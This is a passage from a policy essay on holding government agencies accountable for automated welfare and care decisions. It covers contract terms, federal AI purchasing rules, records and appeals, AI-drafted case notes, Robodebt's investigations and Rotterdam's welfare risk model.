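| Code and test data | The rules or model in a form its staff can examine, who requested each rule, and all test results | The supplier knows that the tool fails people with changeable conditions, but the agency does not |
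| Notice of changes | Thirty days' written notice of any update, with a right to refuse it or restore the old version | A client drops two levels overnight and nobody knows why |
| Logs | For each decision, the answers entered, the software version and the result, in files that the agency owns | The agency finds a fault but cannot find the people it affected |
| Audit rights | Permission for the agency and outside auditors to test the system on cases the supplier has never seen | The supplier adjusts the system to pass a familiar test |
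| Incident reports | Notice of suspected faults within three days, including faults that other customers find | One county discovers an error and its neighbour keeps using the same software for a year |
| Help in litigation | Documents and expert staff for courts, tribunals and the ombudsman, at an agreed price | The agency tells a judge that it cannot explain its own decision |
| Indemnity | Repayment of the agency's losses from the supplier's mistakes, up to a limit | The public pays for everything while the supplier keeps its fee |
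| Exit | Usable copies of the data, six months' support and the right to keep running the system meanwhile | The agency keeps a faulty tool because it cannot afford to leave |

Access to the code may be the least useful of these for a small agency, whose staff might not be able to read it. Test results are easier to understand, and an agency can learn a lot by running its own invented clients through the system. Testing a hundred versions of Keane that differed only in how often they fell at night would have shown that the number of falls did not affect the level.

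The supplier's indemnity should never affect claimants, who should be able to get everything they are owed from the agency without waiting for it to argue with its supplier. Suppose a home-care tool wrongly cuts help for 500 people and fixing this costs $900,000. The logs show that a faulty update caused 300 of the cuts and a rule requested by the agency caused the other 200. The agency pays everybody first and then, if the cases cost about the same, recovers $540,000 from the supplier. Without the logs, each side could blame the other for all 500 cuts.

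These terms do little unless someone at the agency has time to use them. One official oversaw civil rights compliance for TennCare and its more than 50 contractors, and until three days before the trial she was her office's only employee. In January 2022 TennCare put its call centre company on a corrective plan because the company was dealing inconsistently with disabled callers. The plan ended that March, and the official did not regularly check afterwards whether the company was still following the new procedures. TennCare could evidently demand an improvement, but it did not have the staff to make sure it lasted.

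### What American purchasing rules require

The main federal rules on buying AI are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or memo M-25-22. They cover contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and older contracts that agencies have extended since then. The memo still appears to be in force. The policy database AGORA lists it as enacted in *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), and GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, cited it in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

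The memo is strongest on testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time for this. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself, that resembles real use, and that the supplier should not be able to see. The agency may let the supplier do the testing instead, but the results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or, if practicable, reproduce. The contract cannot forbid officials from sharing the results within government. Contracts must also protect the agency from dependence on one supplier, for instance through portable data and rights to code written under the contract.

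The memo is much weaker on updates. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider requiring notice of new features. That seems backwards for a benefits system, because an agency can test a tool thoroughly in March and be using a different version in April. The memo's list of contract terms also omits indemnity and help in litigation.

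A newer federal clause deals with some of this, but only for large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a policy that the General Services Administration (GSA) can use before it completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must disclose any material change that significantly worsens bias, safety or performance within seven days. The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time, and the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that suppliers must also disclose serious breaches of the clause within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms in their standard agreements.

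Seven days is reasonable for an office assistant but slow for a system that sets people's care, because an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year would make about 190 in that time. The clause also would not cover a scoring formula like Keane's or the logic trees in MiDAS.

Neither document binds the states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) urges them to treat purchasing as the first line of defence for responsible AI. A state agency can copy the federal testing terms into its own contracts without waiting for a new law. In the European Union, the AI Act puts some of the duties on suppliers and agencies, so agencies there will have less to negotiate once those duties apply.

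### Whether strict terms drive suppliers away

Suppliers say strict contracts will make them less willing to sell to government. The PSC (2026), an American contractors' association, objected that an earlier draft of the GSA clause imposed unworkable duties on the developers of some openly available models, and asked for lighter compliance burdens. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports an industry group's view that even the final version has "several areas that could hamper technology companies" from selling to the public sector.

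These are predictions by companies that would benefit from easier terms, and the clause is too new to tell whether anyone has stopped bidding. Much of the argument was also about other requirements. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles" among technology companies' main complaints. Those complaints are little evidence of whether a company would refuse to keep logs or announce its updates.

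GSA made concessions to suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft dropped a demand for a licence to use suppliers' systems for any lawful government purpose, protected trade secrets and gave suppliers a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. If a supplier loses a contract through its own fault, the final clause limits what it owes for the cost of shutting down the system to 25 percent of the affected order. But GSA strengthened its power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows it at any time. A large buyer can apparently give way on money and ownership and still keep the powers that matter most for accountability. A small county has much less bargaining power and would do better to buy jointly with its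 neighbours.

The objection is most convincing for indemnity. Suppose a supplier charges $2 million a year and there is a one in twenty chance each year of a failure that costs the agency $20 million. Covering the whole loss would cost the supplier $1 million a year on average, so it would have to raise its price by about half. A small company might not bid, or it might sign and then go bankrupt when the agency needed the money. If the indemnity is limited to $4 million, the average cost falls to $200,000 a year, or a tenth of the price, and the supplier still has a good reason to test its updates. The agency keeps most of the risk, which it can bear more easily than the supplier can.

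Logs and notice of changes are cheap by comparison, since a competent software company already records its versions. If a supplier will not agree to provide them at a reasonable price, the agency should probably not use that supplier's system to decide who gets care.

### Building the system in-house

An agency could avoid many of these negotiations by employing the people who build its tool. Keane's programme head could then have asked them directly to add a question about nights, without paying for a contract change. The agency would own the code and the logs, and no supplier could make leaving more expensive. Its staff would also learn how the system fails, and the agency would keep that knowledge for as long as they stayed.

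A welfare department's technical staff might not stay long, because the department cannot easily match a technology company's salaries. If only two people understand a system, it is at serious risk when one of them resigns. A supplier with twenty customers can also spread the cost of testing among them, and may notice a rare fault in one place before it harms people in another.

Building the software in-house would not necessarily have prevented the harm in Michigan or Tennessee. Michigan's agency wanted its software to settle as much as possible without staff, and a Tennessee official had the final say over the design of TEDS. Public employees can write a rule that treats silence as fraud just as easily as contractors can. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Reason Foundation, sensibly calls for enforceable accountability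 whether the AI comes from a vendor or the agency itself.

The best arrangement for most agencies is probably to buy the software but write the rules and run the tests themselves. Officials would write the questionnaire and the conditions for each level, and a supplier would turn them into a working system. The agency would need at least two employees who could run its own test cases before every update and stop any update that failed. At perhaps $150,000 a year each, they would cost $300,000, or 15 percent of a $2 million contract. A county that cannot afford this could share the employees with four other counties that use the same tool, and each county would pay $60,000.

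## Records, reasons and appeals

A contract can give an agency access to its supplier's logs, but these record only what happened inside the software. For Ruth Keane's assessment, they would contain the ticked answers, the software version and the result, level 3. They would not show that the caseworker had watched Keane walk only in the morning and thought the level was too low. An investigator who had only the logs might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

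In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that an organisation should keep records of the whole process, from the choice to buy a system to the consequences of each decision. They borrow the idea from English administrative law. A court that reviews an official's decision asks whether the official reached it properly, for example by considering all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. It does not usually ask whether the decision was the best one. Cobbe and colleagues think investigators can examine an automated decision in much the same way, mostly without having to understand how the model works.

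They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, each with its own records. The commissioning records matter most in Keane's case because they would include the supplier's test report and whatever reason the programme head had for choosing a questionnaire that does not cover nights.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that organisations record what staff actually do, since this often differs from the official procedure. Keane's agency, for example, may well have a manual that tells supervisors to read the notes. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against keeping everything, because investigators can miss the important entry among thousands, and detailed files about vulnerable people are dangerous if they leak. They proposed the framework but did not test it, so an agency still has to judge what is worth keeping.

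### Telling a wrong input from a faulty rule

A short record of Keane's assessment might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for Keane |
|---|---|
| Input and its source | "Walks independently indoors"; the caseworker saw this in the kitchen at 10.40 am |
| Evidence the tool did not use | Two falls at night, which Keane mentioned; in the notes box |
| System version | Questionnaire 3, software 4.2 |
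| Output | Level 3 of 8, six hours a week |
| What staff saw | Caseworker: the level. Supervisor: the name and level, with the notes closed |
| Reasons for following or changing the output | Caseworker: seems too low, but the rules forbid a change. Supervisor: none given |
| Later changes | None before the fall |

Keane's daughter thinks the caseworker ticked the wrong box. An investigator can check this by comparing the answer with its source. The caseworker saw Keane cross the kitchen without a stick, so the answer was accurate when she gave it. The investigator then applies the agency's written rules to those answers by hand. If the rules gave level 5, the supplier would have coded them wrongly. They give level 3, so the software worked as intended and the fault lies in the rules, which don't account for falls at night.

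If the entry had instead shown that the caseworker copied the answer from an old hospital form, and Keane could no longer walk unaided, the conclusion would be that the input was wrong. Correcting it would solve the problem, but probably only for her. A faulty rule affects everyone with the same answers, so the agency has to find those people.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care. There were errors in both the assessment records and the software. The Verge reported in 2018 that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for one client because the client was an amputee. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A note of what the assessor had seen could have exposed the recording error, but more careful assessments would not have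 corrected the software error.

### When a language model drafts the notes

An investigator can check a tool against the caseworker's notes only if the notes are reliable. A language model that drafts the notes can introduce errors into the evidence.

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in using or governing AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that the person assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. The account is second-hand and does not specify what Copilot got wrong, and a single near miss does not show how common such errors are. But if the social worker had filed the summary unread, the care plan would have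 matched the record, and anyone who later compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

The Ada Lovelace Institute consulted 39 social workers who had used AI transcription tools. One caught a draft that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. Another said that errors had already got into a child's file, which contained wrong names and an irrelevant conversation about somebody's cat.

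An understatement is much harder to notice. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI-generated summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries also tended to omit women's needs or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who reads a single summary of a woman's case has nothing to compare it with. Only the employer or the supplier can realistically test for the bias, by running the same notes through the model twice, changing only the person's sex, and repeating this for many cases.

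Social workers' own notes are not always good either, especially when written late in the evening after several visits. Parker accepts that AI drafts may prove as good as a stretched social worker's notes, or better. In a very small trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks. The social workers reported that it picked up information they had missed in interviews. Parker points out that local authorities have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased the different tools are, so nobody can yet say whether the records are getting better or worse.

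The time savings could be large. A pilot in Swindon cut the time for writing up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). A social worker could spend 20 minutes checking the draft and still save more than two hours. More worryingly, the pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which the department presents as another success. Keane mentioned her falls during an hour-long visit and might not have got round to them in a shorter one.

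### Who answers for the text

Professional guidance mostly holds the social worker accountable. *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025), from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), says social workers are "ultimately" accountable for using AI output, though it expects employers to provide training and clear guidance on the tools they supply. It also asks for closer checking where more is at stake, so a draft recommendation needs more attention than the minutes of a routine meeting.

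Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises research that the regulator commissioned in 2025. The researchers found that, in practice, it was not always clear whether social workers, their managers or the software's makers were accountable for the AI's output. Of 155 social workers surveyed, 24 percent had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Among those who had graduated in the past five years, 86 percent had received no specific preparation for using AI in their work. In October 2026, social workers in Ontario were still contacting their regulator, OCSWSSW, with questions about AI, according to its *Practice Notes* (2026).

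England's first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care came out on 20 November 2026. Announcing it, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. This change of emphasis is welcome, but the guidance is non-statutory (Department for Education, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, 2026).

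People working in special educational needs told Lyu and colleagues about a "liability mismatch" between those who are formally responsible for overseeing AI and those who have the power or skill to do it. Dividing the responsibility would reduce this mismatch. A social worker can fairly answer for whether a note matches what she saw and heard, if she has time to check it. Her employer should answer for choosing the tool, for protecting that time, and for errors that no single reader could detect, such as the understatement of women's needs. If the employer uses the hours saved by the tool to double her visits, she loses the time to check her notes and cannot fairly answer for them.

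The record should also show which text came from a model. An agency can keep the original draft beside the final version, with the name of the person who edited it. It can keep the audio recording until the deadline for an appeal has passed, then delete it to limit the risk to privacy. The client should also get a copy of the notes to check for omissions. If a draft had left out Keane's falls, she would have noticed sooner than an auditor.

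### Notice and reasons that a person can contest

Keane's letter gave no reason for her level, so she could say that six hours was too few but not what the agency had got wrong. Two American cases show how much can depend on knowing the reason.

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula to set the new amounts. Its letters did not explain the cuts, and officials refused to disclose the formula because they considered it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people, a federal court made the state disclose it, which allowed experts to examine how the state had built it. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps, and had based the formula on the rest. In 2016 the court ruled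 that the formula was so arbitrary that it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process.

No participant could have learned this from a better letter. Most people could not have used the formula even if the state had sent it to them. Cobbe and colleagues object to accountability schemes that expect members of the public to understand and challenge the models used to assess them. An agency should therefore give the claimant plain reasons, and give the formula, the test results and the full record to any lawyer or adviser who asks on the claimant's behalf.

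Arkansas failed to give proper notice to individual clients and to the public. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's letters to clients did not adequately explain the cuts to their care. Clients also sued in the state courts, arguing that officials had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017, and a judge struck down the rule behind it in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A letter explaining the cut would have helped her contest it, and proper public notice could have let doctors and disability groups object before the state reduced anyone's hours.

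An agency can also publish a great deal without helping the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithm that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications in *Is This Not Enough?*. The algorithm can approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications, but only an officer can refuse an application. The department published an impact assessment and an expert review that praised the model as transparent because it is a decision tree, a series of simple questions that people can follow.

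Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, about 5 percent of which concerned visitor visas. Applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's refusals. One described a friend who only wanted to change planes in Canada, had about four hours between flights and declared 1,500 Canadian dollars. The refusal gave his "assets and financial situation" as a reason, without indicating how much would have been enough. Others advised applicants to include proof that they owned property or a letter from an employer. People with unusual circumstances were less likely to get useful advice.

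Reddit users are not typical applicants, and since officers make all the refusals, the posts cannot show whether the algorithm influenced any refusal. The officers would not know either, because the department withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from them to avoid swaying their judgement. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, but the officer who signs a refusal therefore cannot explain why the application went into a slower queue, which can be learned only from a complete record.

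Some officials worry that giving detailed reasons would teach people to cheat. Das and colleagues suggest that when the criteria are secret, applicants who guess at them may also present themselves misleadingly, which gives officers more to verify. They did not measure this. In home care the risk of cheating seems small, because an assessor visits the applicant.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but an agency can choose to give them. A reason that a person can contest includes the fact that mattered, where the agency got it, and what would change the result. The agency could have sent Keane this explanation of about 50 words, and Keane could have replied the same day: "You are at level 3. A computer program worked this out from our assessor's answers, mainly that you can walk indoors without help, which she saw at 10.40 in the morning. The calculation did not include your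 falls at night. If you need help at night, please call this number by 14 May."

### An appeal that can change the result

Explaining a refusal does little for an applicant if the person who hears the appeal has to repeat the original calculation. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays a small monthly sum to adults with little or no income. The social security agency checks applicants against bank accounts and government databases. Suppose a woman's sister sends her 700 rand towards a funeral. The bank check counts this as income, which puts her above the monthly limit of 624 rand, and the agency refuses the grant. She appeals, but the rules do not allow new evidence, so the appeal tribunal consults the same bank data and refuses her again.

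The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of them unconstitutional, including the ban on new evidence in appeals and the requirement to apply online. The government sought leave to appeal, which under South African law normally suspends an order until the application and any appeal are decided.

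The reviewer hearing an appeal needs the power to accept new evidence and to substitute a different decision. In Keane's case, new evidence alone would not have been enough, because the rules give no weight to falls at night. The reviewer must be able to set a level the formula would not produce, with written reasons. The reviewer should not be the supervisor who approved the original result.

Deadlines should bind the agency as well as the claimant. American states generally have 90 days to decide a Medicaid appeal, but Keane broke her hip five weeks after her letter arrived. An agency could promise an answer within 20 working days, or within three if a delay could endanger the person. The claimant's time limit should start only when she receives the reasons, because until then she cannot know whether she has grounds to appeal.

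Someone who loses care during a long appeal may be harmed even if she wins. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because a person with no other income cannot wait for a hearing. Under Medicaid, a state must usually give at least ten days' notice before it cuts services, and if the person appeals before the cut takes effect, the services generally continue until the appeal is decided.

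These protections help people who already receive support. Keane was a new applicant, so the agency had no earlier level of support to continue. It could still have started the undisputed six hours at once and, while the appeal was pending, added the extra help her caseworker thought necessary.

### From a few won appeals to a check of all similar cases

Even an excellent appeals process corrects only the cases that people bring, and very few people in Australian home care asked for a review. Those who appeal may mostly have the most persistent relatives, so a fault that affects isolated people could produce hardly any appeals.

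A successful appeal may not help other people affected by the same error. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, but it did not apply them to other people and continued to use averaging until November 2019. An agency can also prevent a ruling by conceding strong cases before the hearing, so that those claimants get the right result but nobody has to decide whether the agency's rule is wrong.

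Suppose that over six months a care tool assesses 400 people whose conditions vary over the day, and places 120 of them too low. Six of the 120 appeal and four win. The appeals office has done its job well, but 116 people still have too little help. The following rule would turn those four successes into a search for the others:

1. The appeals office records the cause of every successful appeal, including those that the agency concedes. It does not report to the programme head, who might prefer to see each case as a one-off.
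2. If a single appeal exposes an unlawful or wrongly coded rule, the agency searches its records at once for everyone whom the rule affected.
3. If three successful appeals within six months share a cause, such as the same illness or the same question, the agency reassesses 20 similar people who did not appeal, chosen at random.
4. If five or more of the 20 have the wrong level, the agency checks all similar cases. It corrects the errors and makes up for what people lost, without requiring them to apply.
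5. The programme head reports the outcome to the appeals office in writing within 60 days, with reasons if the agency has decided to do nothing.

When an appeal reveals an error, the type of error should determine when the agency reviews other cases. One wrong input, such as a misread answer, may be an isolated mistake, so the agency should look for a pattern before it reopens hundreds of files. A miscoded rule, like the one for cerebral palsy in Arkansas, will already have affected other people by the time the first of them wins an appeal, so one successful appeal should be enough to trigger a review.

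Some of these searches will find nothing, because a few successful appeals can share a cause by chance. The rule therefore begins with only 20 reassessments, which would take one person about a week at two hours each. If the group's error rate is no higher than the usual 8 percent, the chance of finding five or more errors among the 20 is only about 2 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent, as in the example, the agency will find that many about three times in four. If it misses the problem, further appeals would give it another chance to find it.

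Reading the remaining files at 20 minutes each would take about 125 hours. Even if reviewers caught only half of the remaining errors, they would correct more than 50 levels. The agency can do this only if its records let it search by illness, answer and software version. If Parkinson's disease appears only in AI-drafted prose, or the model left it out, the search will miss people like Keane.

Correcting results for people who never complained will cost money that the programme head has not budgeted for. This probably explains some of the pressure to treat each appeal as a special case. But if the law entitled those people to more help, the agency already owes it to them, and the amount grows each month it waits.

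## Outside investigation, sanctions and compensation

An agency that keeps losing appeals can still decide not to look for the other people it has wronged. Someone outside the agency then has to establish what happened and stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which continued after several tribunal rulings against it, is probably the most thoroughly investigated example in social services. The last official investigation ended only in March 2026.

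### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the tax figures with the income people had reported. If a claimant didn't supply better evidence, the department used income averaging, which spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

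Suppose Liam, a student, earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $13,000 in total. He then loses his job, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Averaging his earnings over the year gives him an income of $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, he seems to have been overpaid by $175 in each of those 13 fortnights. He gets a demand for $2,275, although he owes nothing.

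Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. It was particularly unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but usually only after asking employers for payroll records. The new scheme left claimants to get the records themselves, and it covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Claimants who had lost payslips from years earlier could end up with a debt.

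Before the scheme began, officials had reason to doubt that averaging was legal. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice against the proposal. Its position was that averaging would require a change in the law, which Parliament never made. The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reports.

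The first woman to challenge the scheme in the Federal Court had her debt cancelled by the department, so the court did not rule on whether the scheme was legal. In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, and the court declared the debt in that case unlawful. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Only $112 million of it was compensation, which came to less than $300 per person.

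### What carries over to AI

Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, which Liam could have checked on his phone, and the scheme involved no machine learning. Secret or complicated code therefore can't explain why it lasted so long.

A better algorithm would not have made the scheme lawful either. The law required actual earnings, and a model that estimated fortnightly earnings correctly for 95 percent of people would still have produced only estimates. Among 400,000 people, it would have been wrong about 20,000. The scheme might even have lasted longer with such a model, because fewer people would have complained and officials could more easily have dismissed those who did.

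Robodebt's other features could also recur with AI. The department applied one faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people, removed the staff who might have noticed the fault, and left claimants to prove their innocence. The main difference is that outsiders could work out what was wrong with Robodebt once they knew the department averaged incomes, whereas investigators of a trained model may need the model itself and the data behind it.

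### What the investigations achieved

A new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, in August 2022. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and made 56 recommendations. The government accepted all of them, at least in principle, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

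The commission's evidence suggested that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and the class action's lawyers used this to seek more money for the victims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, more than four times the original compensation. The victims could get more for the same losses because there was now better evidence of what officials had known.

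The Australian Public Service Commission separately found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but none lost their jobs. The commission could not penalise those who had already left.

Holmes had also referred six people to the national anti-corruption body, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The body at first declined to investigate. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, hundreds of complaints led an inspector to examine that decision, and she found it was flawed because the head of the body had a conflict of interest. The investigation started in April 2025.

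In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had told two Department of Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. The commission was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead ministers, because by then colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme didn't need a new law.

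Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply. In a second reply, which she knew was misleading, she presented the advice as relating to a different proposal and said that changes to the use of averaging had removed the need for new legislation.

The other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Monash Lens explains that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors either, because a criminal court cannot use what they admitted under compulsion. Without those admissions, a jury could reasonably have doubted what each knew or intended.

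Both findings were about deceiving other officials, not choosing a bad method. If Withnell had openly recommended averaging and everyone had believed it lawful, Liam would have received the same demand. The threat of punishment therefore can't replace checking the method. The threat could still have helped, because the people deceived were responsible for checking the scheme. If the Ombudsman had received honest answers in 2017, the scheme might have ended two years earlier.

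The findings did little to remedy the faulty system. They came 11 years after the first deception and more than six years after averaging stopped, and they brought no repayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no new recommendations because it thought earlier reforms to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent similar corruption.

### Safeguards and permissions since Robodebt

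One of those reforms, now in force, obliges officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations (Federal Register of Legislation, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, 2025). This duty is useful because investigators can't request a document they don't know exists. But it relies on officials answering honestly, so the Ombudsman also needs to be able to search an agency's records directly.

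Holmes also recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. Australia still has no such law. According to Brennan, Sacher and Santow's *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026), parliament had by 2024 passed 46 separate provisions allowing a computer to make decisions under particular acts, many without safeguards. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government asked the attorney-general in July 2026 to develop a framework. The information commissioner had found that only 4 of 23 agencies with permission to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

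Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September, would require that people can override high-risk systems and would give claimants a fast review. It would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit automated systems, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill is still before parliament and has had no recorded vote, and private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

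Meanwhile, parliament has allowed more automation. Its changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, passed on 19 August 2026 and received final approval the next day (NDIS, 2026). The changes let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs even for decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Brennan and colleagues believe no earlier Australian law had explicitly allowed this.

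The program cannot exercise discretion freely. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive must first publish a decision tree. In the tree, some objective facts always lead to approval and others to refusal, and the program must pass any other case to a person. For example, the program could approve a low-cost aid that is on an agreed list and fits the person's existing plan. Letters must disclose that a program made the decision, and the agency must report each year on decisions that the chief executive replaced.

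Brennan and colleagues object that fixed categories can't capture the needs of many disabled people, and that the minister can add further kinds of decision later. They would generally allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. This seems a sensible compromise, because someone wrongly refused a $200 shower chair may fall, while the public loses only $200 if the program wrongly approves one.

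The law treats the program's decisions as the chief executive's own, so there is always a person who has to answer for them. She also has the authority to replace a wrong decision, but she may not have the time. Under the original bill only she could do this, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's two summaries of later amendments, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) and *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), list no change to that power. If programs made 200,000 decisions a year and got 1 percent wrong, she would have to correct about eight every working day. Participants keep their existing rights to a review, but a member of staff who notices an obvious mistake should be able to correct it without waiting for a review or for the chief executive.

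The amendments added two protections that Robodebt's victims lacked. The agency must explain any debt to the participant and allow 28 days for a reply before deciding whether to recover it. It must also publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which is hardly enough time to test a decision tree and object to it.

### When the law changes and the software does not

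Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements for their payments. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, so they could consider the person's circumstances, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

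Ordinary software tests could easily have missed this fault. If the department had run stored test cases every night, the system would have passed every time, because the law had changed but the code had not. An agency therefore needs a list that links each coded rule to the section of law behind it. When parliament amends a section, the agency head should have to confirm in writing that staff have updated every rule linked to it, or stop using any rules that have not been updated.

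The department suspended the most severe penalties from 2024 and planned to resume them in late October 2026. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department promised the necessary software changes and better training, while advocates said the government had not shown how it had addressed the unlawful decisions. An outside auditor could largely settle this disagreement by testing the new version on old cases, including some of the 964, and publishing the results before the penalties resumed.

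### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model combined 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators come to their homes and count toothbrushes.

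Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years getting access to the system. The city released the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It then sent charts of the data in a web file, and the journalists found that the file contained the underlying records, without names. The city confirmed that this was a mistake.

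Because the journalists had the model and the data, they could test how changing one fact about a person affected the score. They made two copies of the records, set everyone in one to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. The records set to female were 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. This test is much more informative than comparing real men with real women, who may differ in many other ways.

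The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people got higher risk scores, so the model had learned its most important pattern from very few young people. An outsider who had seen only the scores could have noticed that young people scored higher, but not that the city had so little evidence for treating them as risky.

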